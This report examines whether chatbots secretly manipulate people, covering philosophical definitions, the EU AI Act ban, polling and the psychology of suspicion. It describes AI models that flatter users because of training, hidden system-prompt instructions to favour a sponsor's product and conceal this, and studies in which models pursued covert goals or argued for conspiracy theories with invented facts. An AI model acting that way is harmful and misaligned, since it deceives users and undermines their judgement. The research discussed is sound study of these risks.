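# Are chatbots secretly manipulating people? Public fears and the evidence on AI persuasion

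## What it means for a chatbot to manipulate someone covertly

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, run on large language models, which have learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. People ask them for facts, advice about health and money, product tips and help thinking about politics. Some people suspect that chatbots are quietly changing what large numbers of people think, buy or vote for, and that somebody arranged this.

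People worried about hidden influence before chatbots existed. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) mentions Vance Packard, who in 1957 accused advertisers of exploiting people's subconscious weaknesses, and the more recent charges that the political advertising firm Cambridge Analytica manipulated voters. Chatbots add something new, according to *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly from Google DeepMind. A chatbot replies to what the user has just written, so manipulation can adjust as the conversation goes on. Conversations can also run long, which leaves room for influence in steps too small to notice, and most are never reviewed by a human.

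### The claim as an argument

In plain words, the popular claim is that chatbots are secretly changing what large numbers of people think or do. For that to be true, four premises have to hold together:

1. Capability: chatbots can change people's minds or choices.
2. Concealment: they can do so without users noticing.
3. Accumulation: it happens often enough in everyday use to matter.
4. Agency: someone or something makes it happen, whether a company, a government, an advertiser, a campaign or the process that trains the model.

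Each premise needs its own evidence. If people change their views after a chatbot openly argues for a policy, that is evidence of capability but not of concealment. A person who thought each of the four premises was 70% likely, and treated them as independent, should give the whole claim only about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The premises are not really independent, since a company bent on steering its users would look for methods that work and that users miss. The true probability could therefore be higher, but it cannot exceed that of the least likely premise.

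Agency is the loosest of the four. A training process has no intentions, but it can skew a chatbot's answers as reliably as an advertiser can. A deliberate plan and a side effect of training may produce the same answer, but who is to blame and how to fix it differ a good deal.

### Persuasion, manipulation and hidden influence

El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence on a belief or action that the target could, at least in theory, resist. They divide it into rational persuasion, which uses "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence", and manipulation, which works "by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information" in ways likely to damage people's autonomy or the quality of their decisions. Heuristics are mental shortcuts, and cognitive biases are the predictable errors they lead to. Deception, the planting of false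 beliefs, is a special case of manipulation.

Neither secrecy nor intent appears in that definition. It classifies outputs, so a text can be manipulative whatever anybody meant by it.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. They treat hiddenness as the only strictly necessary condition, and exploiting a weakness or targeting a particular person as means of imposing the influence. In one of their examples, someone loves martinis but ought not to drink. Friends who openly tempt this person with martinis are not being manipulative. Other friends post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that the person will see them but not revealing their plan. This counts as manipulation, even though the articles are true and the person ends up better off, because the person doesn't know that the friends are trying to influence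 the decision.

This account also requires that the hiding be intentional and that the influence succeed. Since success is hard to establish from outside, Susser and colleagues also use the term "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

The philosopher Michael Klenk denies that manipulation has to be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he borrows a counterexample from fellow philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She cancels the trip out of guilt, even though she can see exactly what he is doing. Klenk adds the example of a woman who works in online marketing and recognises the baby-product advertisements targeted at her as her thirtieth birthday nears, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Susser and colleagues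 reply that a person who knows about the pressure either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist it but does not, and so acts on bad reasons. Many readers will still see the father as a manipulator.

Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view wrongly makes manipulation depend on whether the target notices the influence. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the view implies that no manipulation took place, even though the salesman did just what he would have done with a more gullible customer. The notion of manipulative practices somewhat weakens this objection, because the sales tactic counts as a manipulative practice whether or not it works.

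Klenk defines manipulation by carelessness instead of secrecy. On his account, someone acts manipulatively when they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something, and do not care whether their method reveals to that person any reasons for doing so. This includes parents who steer small children without explaining why, which Klenk accepts because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition.

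The popular claim is that chatbots manipulate people "secretly", so it is true only if the influence is hidden, whether or not manipulation always requires concealment. This report therefore treats manipulation and concealment as separate questions. It uses "persuasion" to mean changing someone's mind or choice by giving reasons or information that the person can inspect and reject. "Manipulation" means influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their judgement or exploiting its weaknesses. "Covert influence" means influence whose aim or source is hidden from the person influenced.

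### Four invented cases

Suppose a town is about to vote on a new tram line. A campaign group puts a chatbot on its website with a notice that it argues for the tram, and the chatbot gives accurate figures on cost and passengers. In a second version, the chatbot carries the same notice but also assures voters that fares will not rise, although the published plan raises them by half. In a third case, a shopping assistant recommends a kettle and says only true things about it, but the manufacturer pays for the recommendation and the shopper never learns this. In a fourth, a general-purpose chatbot calls a user's weak business plan brilliant because people rated flattering answers higher while the company was training the model.

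| Case | Covert? | El-Sayed and colleagues | Susser and colleagues | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open argument, true facts | No | Rational persuasion | Persuasion | Depends on why the campaign chose its arguments |
| Open argument, false facts | No | Manipulative | Manipulative if someone meant to deceive | Manipulative if the campaign did not care whether the claims gave real reasons |
| Undisclosed sponsor | Yes | Unclear | Manipulative | Manipulative if the sponsor did not care whether shoppers saw real reasons |
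| Rewarded flattery | Yes, though nobody planned it | Manipulative | Not manipulative, unless someone hides it on purpose | Depends on whether anyone had the aim |

The honest tram chatbot could still be manipulative, depending on how the campaign chose its arguments. If the campaign chose them because they show voters why the tram is worth having, the chatbot is not manipulative on any of the three accounts. If the campaign tested thousands of messages and kept whichever moved the most votes, and these merely happened to be true, the chatbot is manipulative on Klenk's account, even though voters would see the same text.

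The voter given the false fares can see the aim and source of the influence, so it is not covert, but cannot see that the fares are false. Susser and colleagues count nearly all deception as manipulation, because people who know that someone is influencing them can still be wrong about how. They would disagree with El-Sayed and colleagues if the error were an accident, such as a hallucination (a false statement that a language model produces without anyone having planned it), because the hidden-influence view requires someone to intend the hiding, while misrepresentation is enough under the 2024 definition.

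The sponsored kettle is the clearest case of covert influence, and researchers have run a version of it with people shopping for eBooks. The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues fits it badly, because the statements are true and the assistant need not exploit any bias. To count the case as manipulation under that definition, one would have to argue that passing off an advertisement as impartial advice misrepresents information. A later definition from an overlapping team fits the case more easily. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as deliberately subverting "honesty, transparency, and human autonomy", and lists transparent goals among the marks of rational persuasion. Under the working definitions above, the kettle case is both covert and manipulative, because the shopper is deceived about whose interests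 the advice serves.

The accounts differ most on flattery. It exploits a common weakness and leads to worse decisions, so it counts as manipulation for El-Sayed and colleagues and under the working definition. Susser and colleagues require an intention to hide, which could still exist if managers learned of the flattery, saw that it kept users coming back and chose to keep quiet. Klenk requires a manipulator with an aim, but leaves open whether software could be one.

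### The European Union's ban

The EU includes its own version of this concept in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Article 5(1)(a), as given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits marketing, deploying or using AI that relies on "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". Those affected must also have taken "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and the result must cause someone "significant harm" or be "reasonably likely" to.

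In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on how to interpret the ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary on the guidelines, the ban can apply even when people notice a manipulative technique, if they cannot resist it. Here the law is closer to Klenk's view than to that of Susser and colleagues. The ban can also apply where the provider did not intend to manipulate anyone, unless the result was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions. That reading is slightly hard to reconcile with the word "purposefully", and a court might take a stricter view. The ban does not cover emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate, or hallucinations that the provider has warned users about.

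The Act defines harm much more narrowly than the philosophers do. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which any attempt at manipulation does by undermining a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. Article 5(1)(a) covers only serious outcomes. The false claim about tram fares would probably not qualify. Reuters summed up the guidelines as forbidding websites to use AI to trick users into spending money, in Foo (2025), *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, but one overpriced kettle is hard to describe as significant harm. The guidelines consider scale and cumulative effects, so a large scheme might be treated differently. EU consumer law also sets a lower bar, requiring only that a practice be likely to influence an average consumer's decision to buy.

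A flattering chatbot comes closest to falling under the AI Act's ban when its user is unwell. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, considers therapy chatbots that reinforce a person's low mood over weeks or months, through conversations that each seem insignificant. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but Krook thinks it is unlikely to prevent this kind. He also doubts that telling people they are talking to an AI helps much, citing evidence that this can make them trust it more.

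The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. The rules for enforcing it did not apply until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most of the member states consulted for that report saw no need to change the list of banned practices, noting that there was little practical experience to judge it by. In July 2026 the EU nevertheless amended Article 5 to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, but it left the wording of the manipulation ban unchanged. The new bans are set to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, a page on an independent legal-information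 site.

### Where a tilt comes from

The shopping assistant and the flattering chatbot are probably biased for different reasons. The assistant's bias most likely comes from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator, the business running the service, gives the model and that users normally do not see. The operator's software puts this text before the user's first message, and the model generates its reply as a continuation of all the text before it. One sentence is enough to create the kettle case, if it tells the model to recommend the sponsor's kettle first when several fit the request and not to mention this instruction. The operator can add or remove such a sentence in minutes, and the change affects every user of the service at once. In May 2025, a changed system prompt caused Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to keep bringing up South Africa in unrelated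 conversations.

To study manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, using Google's model Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, the system prompt gave the model a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, the prompt gave the covert goal without the tactics and told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A control group read information cards instead of chatting. The cards were slanted too, so that the studies did not simply compare one-sided with balanced information. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced participants, so counting those tactics in a transcript is a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people.

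The flattering chatbot's slant comes from post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text. In a common form of post-training, people compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. If they tend to prefer praise and agreement, the model can become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. A company could also deliberately reward answers that favour a product or a political position.

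A system prompt is text that an employee can leak or an auditor can read. A slant from post-training is spread across the billions of numbers that make up the model and isn't written out anywhere in it, so outsiders usually have to infer it by comparing many answers.

### How to read the experiments

Most of the evidence on the four premises comes from experiments, and the honest tram chatbot can illustrate how researchers report them. Suppose researchers run a survey experiment, in which they pay 2,000 adults to complete an online questionnaire. A random half chat with the tram chatbot, and the rest chat with the same model about gardening. Everyone then rates their support for the tram from 0 to 100. Because the groups were assigned at random, any difference between them that is larger than chance would produce must come from the conversations.

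Suppose the tram group averages 56 on a 0 to 100 scale and the gardening group averages 50. The effect is 6 percentage points, where one percentage point is one unit on the scale. The term also describes the difference between two percentages. If 46% of the tram group and 40% of the gardening group would vote yes, the gap is also 6 percentage points, although a headline could truthfully call it a 15% increase.

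Whether 6 points is a lot depends on how widely people already differ. The standard deviation (SD) measures that spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of answers lie within one SD of the average. If the SD here is 24 points, the effect is 6/24 = 0.25 SD, and the average person in the tram group would be more favourable than about 60% of the gardening group. Dividing by the SD also lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. A shift of 0.4 on a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.6 is also 0.25 SD.

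The margin of error around the 6 points also depends on sample size. With 1,000 people in each group, it is about 2 points either way. With 100 in each, it would be nearly 7, so the researchers could not rule out that the chatbot had no effect.

A field experiment tests the same question in ordinary life. Suppose the campaign sends a letter with a link to the chatbot to 10,000 households picked at random from 20,000, later surveys all of them, and finds that one in ten of the households sent the link opened the chat. If the conversation moves those people by 6 points and the letter does nothing to anyone else, the average across all the households that received the link rises by only 0.6 points. This average is the intent-to-treat effect, which counts everyone assigned to a treatment, including people it never reached. The gap between 6 and 0.6 is due to exposure, meaning whether a message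 reaches a person. A survey experiment largely removes that gap, because participants usually have to finish the chat to collect their fee.

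## What surveys show people believe about chatbots and manipulation

No pollster appears to have asked people directly whether they think the chatbot they use is secretly manipulating them. Recent polls cover worry about AI, trust in AI companies and comfort with AI in politics. The share of the public that believes in secret manipulation is therefore unknown, and any claim that "most people" do is based on answers to other questions.

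### The nearest questions

The polling company YouGov (2026) came closest to asking about manipulation by chatbots, in a survey of 1,099 US adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026. It asked how concerned they were that AI might lead to various harms, including "manipulation of human behavior". Of those surveyed, 53% were very concerned about this and another 27% were somewhat concerned.

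These answers don't show that 80% of Americans believe chatbots are secretly manipulating people, because people can worry about something without believing it has happened. YouGov also didn't specify who would be doing the manipulating or how, so some respondents may have been thinking of a chatbot and others of a scam call in a cloned voice. Much of the 80% may reflect general unease about AI, since a majority was concerned about each of the 15 harms listed, from 65% for the reinforcement of societal biases to 81% for the erosion of privacy and for deepfakes (realistic but fake video or audio).

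Fewer people name a given worry when they have to choose between several. *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026), a blog post that appears to repost a Daily Mail story, says the polling company J.L. Partners surveyed more than 3,000 Americans between December 2025 and February 2026. Some 37% put AI-powered fraud among their top three concerns, 32% chose inaccurate information from chatbots, and only 18% chose political bias. J.L. Partners (2025) polled 1,000 registered voters for the newspaper's website in December, and J.L. Partners (2026) polled another 1,037 in January, which fits the description, but the percentages are second-hand. They also measure priorities, so a person who is sure that chatbots are politically slanted may still worry more about fraud.

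Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, describes a study by the website Clearer Thinking in which 403 US participants rated 16 worries about AI in October 2025. AI "used for scams or to manipulate" came second, behind misinformation. The examples shown to participants included fake text messages, cloned voices, phishing and highly personalised marketing emails, but not an ordinary chatbot that subtly slants its answers. Ideological bias, which the study defined to include AI deliberately engineered to take a political stance, came eighth. Most worries in the middle of the list had similar scores, so exact ranks matter little, but participants were clearly more worried about scams and manipulation than about most of the others. Many Americans who tell pollsters they fear manipulation by AI may therefore be thinking of fraud.

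### Four beliefs that polls blur

People who are suspicious of chatbots might believe that AI is bad for society, that other people will misuse it, that chatbots are biased, or that chatbots are secretly influencing them personally. Polls provide a lot of evidence about the first two beliefs but very little about the last.

**AI is bad for society.** In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. People who distrust the companies may find it easier to believe that chatbots secretly steer users, but they can also be pessimistic about AI for other reasons. In the YouGov survey, for example, 64% expected AI to reduce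 the number of jobs in the United States.

**Many people fear that others will misuse AI.** In the YouGov survey, 63% of respondents were very concerned about deepfakes, the highest share for any issue, and 56% were very concerned about political propaganda. A computer scientist commenting on Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US poll published in September, concluded that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Neither fear requires a chatbot to mislead its own user, since someone who has never used a chatbot can still watch a fake video of a politician.

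More people distrust AI to be unbiased than trust it. When YouGov asked how much people trusted AI to "make unbiased decisions", 56% said not much or not at all, and 32% said a great deal or a fair amount. "Decisions" could refer to hiring or lending as easily as to a chatbot's answers, so a study that showed people actual answers is more useful. *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Stanford University researchers put questions on 30 political issues to 24 models and collected more than 180,000 judgements of the answers from Americans.

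*AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the researchers, describes a later round from the late summer of 2025. People read answers to contentious questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, and said whether each was slanted and in which direction. On average, they rated all the major models except Google's Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and Grok as the furthest left, despite Elon Musk's hostility to "woke" AI. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five models compared. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted.

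The researchers had told the people who made these judgements to look for slant, which users may not do on their own. The Center for News, Technology and Innovation interviewed chatbot users in October 2025 and found "a general trust of AI chatbots alongside a general distrust of news media", as quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026). MRC, a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as left-wing bias in technology, argues that users who called chatbots unbiased did not recognise the slant. That may be right, but these users could also have been comparing chatbots with news outlets they thought were worse, or asking about subjects where political slant rarely arises. Interviews are useful for learning how people reason, but not for measuring how common a view is.

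The most relevant figures on whether people think chatbots are secretly influencing them come from a Pew question about usefulness. Among all US adults, 28% said using chatbots helped how informed they were, 5% said it hurt, and 16% said it did neither. About half of adults use chatbots, so nearly six in ten users feel better informed and one in ten feel worse informed. Those answers would be surprising if most users thought chatbots were misleading them, although a person can feel better informed and still suspect a slant.

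Users have doubts, but mostly about accuracy. The security company F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026. Some 42% of the users said they sometimes felt uncertain because they could not tell whether a response was accurate. Yet 47% said they did not question a response further if it sounded right. F-Secure's published results do not separate worry that a chatbot has made a mistake from suspicion that someone wants it to mislead.

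People also tend to expect AI to affect society more than their own lives. In the YouGov survey, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, while 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43% of participants were more concerned about society than about themselves, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. This could be the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media influence other people more than oneself, though some harms, such as unemployment, might really fall mainly on others. Either way, a poll about society can't show how many people feel manipulated themselves. It might still measure belief in the popular claim, which is about "large numbers of people" and doesn't require believers to include themselves.

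### How wording changes the answer

Most of these polls ask about "AI", and respondents do not all take that to mean chatbots. Their answers about AI manipulating people are therefore a poor substitute for answers about chatbots. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind, chatbots were the most common answer, but only 29% gave it. Others named robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), or generative AI and language models (6%).

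Small changes in the wording of a trust question can also produce very different results. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans did not trust AI much or at all. The survey firm Talker Research polled 1,200 US adults and reported that 86% distrust AI results, summarising them as people who "don't fully trust" what AI tells them. Someone who relies on a chatbot every day but checks medical advice with a doctor could fall into that group. When YouGov's spring survey asked about trust in AI to provide accurate information, 47% trusted it and 45% did not.

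In F-Secure's survey of 280 people who do not use chatbots, 16% chose scams as a reason for staying away. When asked which security features would matter to them, 46% chose detection of "AI-generated scams or manipulation", more than chose any other feature. F-Secure concludes that people have this worry but don't reveal it until they are asked a different question. But protection may simply appeal to people when it is offered, and a list of security features suggests that there is something to fear. The feature also combines scams with manipulation, so the answers can't show whether people wanted to detect one, the other or both.

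Other questions are about what people think chatbots should do. In a separate survey of 1,082 US adult citizens in April, YouGov (2026) found that 73% thought publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to recommend how people vote, while 8% thought they should. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that 63% of 1,000 US adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate in the midterm elections. People could give either answer because chatbots make mistakes or because they think voters should decide for themselves, and a chatbot that recommends a candidate is influencing people openly rather than secretly.

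A direct question would have to name chatbots, mention a hidden aim and ask about likelihood rather than concern. One version is "How likely is it that the chatbot you use most often is designed to change your opinions without telling you?" A pollster could ask a random half of the sample this question and ask the other half the same question about other people's opinions, to see how far respondents exempt themselves. A separate question about unintended slant would also help, because the word "designed" excludes a chatbot whose flattery is an unintended result of its training.

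### Users, parties and countries

People who use AI a lot are less gloomy about it overall, but just as gloomy about some of its effects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from 1,320 US adults surveyed in June and July 2026. In the past month, non-users had not used AI, light users had used it between once and a few times, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day. The table shows the percentage of each group that expected AI to have a negative impact over the next ten years.

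| Expected negative impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US as a whole | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

The 25-point gap on the country as a whole is too large to be due to chance. The eight-point gap on news and information could be due to chance, since there were only 253 non-users. So heavy users may like what AI does for them while sharing other people's fear that it is worsening what everyone reads.

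It is not clear that using AI reassures people, because those who distrust it may avoid it. In Annenberg's previous survey, in February and March, 47% of light users and 46% of non-users were negative about AI's impact on the country, compared with 34% of heavy users. In Pew's survey, adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

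The gap between Republicans and Democrats seems to be growing, at least on general questions about AI. In 2024, Pew found that 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in AI companies. By February 2026, the figure had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

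The parties look much more alike on bias. In YouGov's spring survey, 35% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans trusted AI to make unbiased decisions. They may have different biases in mind. Republicans saw more left-wing slant in the Stanford study, while Democrats have less confidence in the companies. A poll that asked directly about hidden steering might find that both parties are similarly suspicious but disagree about who is behind the steering.

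Almost all of this polling is American, so there are few comparisons between countries. F-Secure combined its US and UK respondents because their answers differed by only a few points, which is some evidence that Britons and Americans feel much the same. This isn't evidence about countries where people have different experiences of the press, the state or technology companies.

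## Why the belief comes easily

Many more Americans expect AI to affect society a lot than expect it to affect their own lives a lot, and social scientists have studied such gaps for decades. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), and argued that people may act on how they think a message will affect others, even if it has persuaded nobody. He told a story from the Second World War in which Japanese planes dropped leaflets on a unit of Black American soldiers on Iwo Jima, telling them that this was a white man's war. Commanders withdrew the unit the next day, although there was no sign that the leaflets had swayed any of them.

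### Other people as the easy targets

Davison also drew on two American surveys from 1945, which Monck quotes in *The Third Person Effect*. Nearly four in five respondents said that the mass killings of Jews in Europe had not changed their own attitudes towards Jews. Yet in one of the surveys, more than half expected other people's attitudes to change. Davison left open which judgement was wrong, and asked whether people might underestimate the effects on themselves. If they do, the fact that few people feel influenced by chatbots is weak evidence that chatbots have no influence.

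The gap is well established. In 2008, Ye Sun, Zhongdang Pan and Lijiang Shen pooled the results of 60 papers in a meta-analysis and found an average gap of about 0.65 standard deviations. It was wider for messages that people think it undesirable to be influenced by, which would presumably include secret manipulation by a chatbot.

In *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible* (2023), Altay and Acerbi asked about 300 people in the UK and 300 in the US how dangerous misinformation is, and how well they, their friends and family, and people in general could spot it. The more participants rated their own ability above other people's, the more dangerous they thought misinformation was. The correlation was about 0.3 in both countries, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Dislike of new technology, belief in a dangerous world and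 belief in simple solutions to social problems were all weaker predictors. The link came mostly from participants' doubts about people in general, and hardly at all from doubts about friends and family.

Even so, all the factors in the study explained only about a tenth of the variation in worry. The link may also reflect sensible reasoning, since anyone who thinks the public can't spot lies has a good reason to worry about lies. Across the surveys, 77% of participants thought they were less vulnerable than people in general. They couldn't all be right if they were representative of the population, because at most half of a population can be less vulnerable than its median member. But the participants came from a website for paid research volunteers and were fairly well educated, so more than half of them could really have been less vulnerable than the national median.

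Studies of AI have found similar gaps. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, surveyed 1,004 Americans, who tended to think they used ChatGPT more critically, ethically and efficiently than others did. The size of this gap depended on how much people thought they knew about ChatGPT, not how much they actually knew.

Chen and Chiu (2026), in *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, showed 497 people in Taiwan false health messages, some written by GPT-4 and some adapted from real rumours. Participants told the two apart with 53% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Those who rated their AI literacy more highly saw a larger gap between themselves and others, while those who found the messages hard to judge saw a smaller one. The study used a convenience sample and short messages of the kind people forward. Conversations with a chatbot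 might work differently, because a user who has checked and corrected its answers has some evidence of their own vigilance but no evidence of other people's.

### How gullible people are

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that fears of mass manipulation rest on a mistaken view of other people. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), he argues that humans are generally vigilant about what others tell them. He explained the evolutionary reasoning in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Communication can last only if it benefits both senders and receivers on average. If listening had mostly harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening. Humans instead rely on others for most of what they know, so they must be reasonably good at rejecting harmful messages. They do this by checking whether a claim fits what they already believe, whether the arguments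 for it are good, and whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning.

Mercier thinks people more often go wrong by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. People who refuse vaccines, for example, have usually heard the accurate account and not believed it. He told 80,000 Hours that he was not worried about AI persuasion, because the scarce resource is attention, and a propagandist who uses AI to produce another thousand articles still has to get somebody to read them. He added that he did not know much about large language models.

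Neither argument fully applies to chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice is already paying attention to the answer. And when an operator hides its aim, the user loses one of the main cues for vigilance, which is whether the speaker has an interest in being believed. Small decisions are another weak point. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that people are not gullible just because shelf position or a small discount affects which brand of soda they buy, since the brands are nearly identical. But it notes that this responsiveness creates opportunities for manipulation.

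An experiment on conspiracy theories also suggests that vigilance offers limited protection. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 1,092 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, and fell by 12.1 points when they told it to argue against it. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. Most of the theories were false, and the model supported them partly with invented facts, yet participants rated it as about equally unbiased in both roles.

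Truth had some advantage, because arguing against a theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguing in favour. A later conversation correcting the false claims lowered belief in the theory to below its starting level. Still, many participants did not spot false claims on their own.

### Seeing intentions behind the words

People readily see intentions in things that have none. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and nearly all the students described the shapes as characters who chased, bullied or rescued each other. Chatbots give much stronger cues of intention than moving shapes do. In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. He later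 recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

In 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published a survey of 300 Americans. About two-thirds attributed at least some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and those who used it more attributed more. When an answer seems to come from a mind, people naturally ask what that mind wants. This habit was sound until recently, because any fluent argument came from a person who had a reason for making it.

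A user might think that a chatbot has a hidden purpose, or that the company that owns it does. Either belief can make an accidental slant seem deliberate. For instance, a user who notices flattery may conclude that the company planned it to keep customers coming back, when it could be a side effect of training.

This explanation is less well supported than the third-person effect. The studies show that people see minds in machines, but not that this leads them to believe in secret manipulation. Seeing a mind in a chatbot could have the opposite effect, since people who think of it as a friend may trust it more.

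### What a hidden culprit offers

A suspicion begins to resemble a conspiracy theory when it involves a secret plan. Benjamin Dow, a management researcher who studies belief in conspiracy theories, defines them as explanations that attribute events to secret plots by powerful actors with malevolent aims. In *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form of conspiracy theories* (2026), an essay for the magazine The Skeptic, he stresses that such theories can be true, because organisations do coordinate in secret and mislead the public. He thinks it is reasonable to suspect AI companies of withholding information. His example of a suspicion that goes too far is the belief that these companies are building AI to destroy jobs so that citizens will depend on a universal basic income.

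By this definition, only some versions of the popular claim are conspiracy theories, such as the belief that several companies are jointly steering voters. The belief that training has given a chatbot a political slant would not count.

Dow says that conspiracy theories appeal to people because they help them make sense of uncertainty, feel secure and in control, and feel connected to others, and that AI tends to activate all three needs. Suppose a woman's brother changes his politics during a year of frequent chatbot use. He may also have changed jobs, made new friends and watched a lot of news, but blaming the chatbot is much simpler. It also identifies a company that people can boycott, sue or regulate. If her friends share the suspicion, the group can believe they see what others miss.

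Psychologists have studied these needs mostly in connection with other conspiracy theories. The University of Regina's *Conspiracy theories*, a summary of the research, says that people who prefer clear, intentional explanations are more prone to conspiratorial thinking, and that feelings of powerlessness or anxiety can make such theories appealing. But in 2020, Ana Stojanov and Jamin Halberstadt pooled experiments that had made people feel less in control, and found little overall effect on their belief in conspiracies. Karen Douglas, Robbie Sutton and Aleksandra Cichocka, who proposed the three kinds of motive in 2017, warned that conspiracy theories may attract people without satisfying their needs.

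People who suspect chatbots are not necessarily suspicious of everything. *New psychology research challenges a popular explanation for why conspiracy theories cluster* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of nearly 30,000 people in 17 country samples, which suggests that a general conspiracy mindset is rarely central to people's conspiracy beliefs. Suspicion of chatbots may depend more on what a person thinks of particular companies. *Making Sense of Conspiracy Theories* (Knight, 2024) raises the possibility that conspiracy theories are a symptom of collapsing trust in institutions rather than its cause. That would fit the finding that most Americans have little confidence in AI companies.

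People may also hold the belief loosely. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that employees who have seen real evidence of wrongdoing by powerful people tend to keep quiet out of fear, whereas conspiracy theorists happily accuse the CIA in public. Someone who says that chatbots are brainwashing everyone but still asks one for dinner ideas may not expect to be brainwashed. Mercier also suggests that the more widely people voice a theory about a powerful group, the less likely it is to be true, but this is unconvincing for AI companies in democracies, where critics usually have little to fear.

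### Why noticing nothing settles so little

A user who sees no sign of manipulation might conclude that there is none, or that it must be very skilful. Neither conclusion follows, because the user would probably notice nothing whether or not the chatbot was manipulating them. The second conclusion also resembles the reasoning of conspiracy theorists, who, Dow warns, often reinterpret contrary evidence as further proof of the plot.

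To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot is steering them. They have a 95% chance of noticing nothing all month if it is, and a 98% chance if it isn't. The second figure is below 100% because people sometimes imagine influence that isn't there. After a month of noticing nothing, their estimate should fall only slightly, from 20% to 19.5%.

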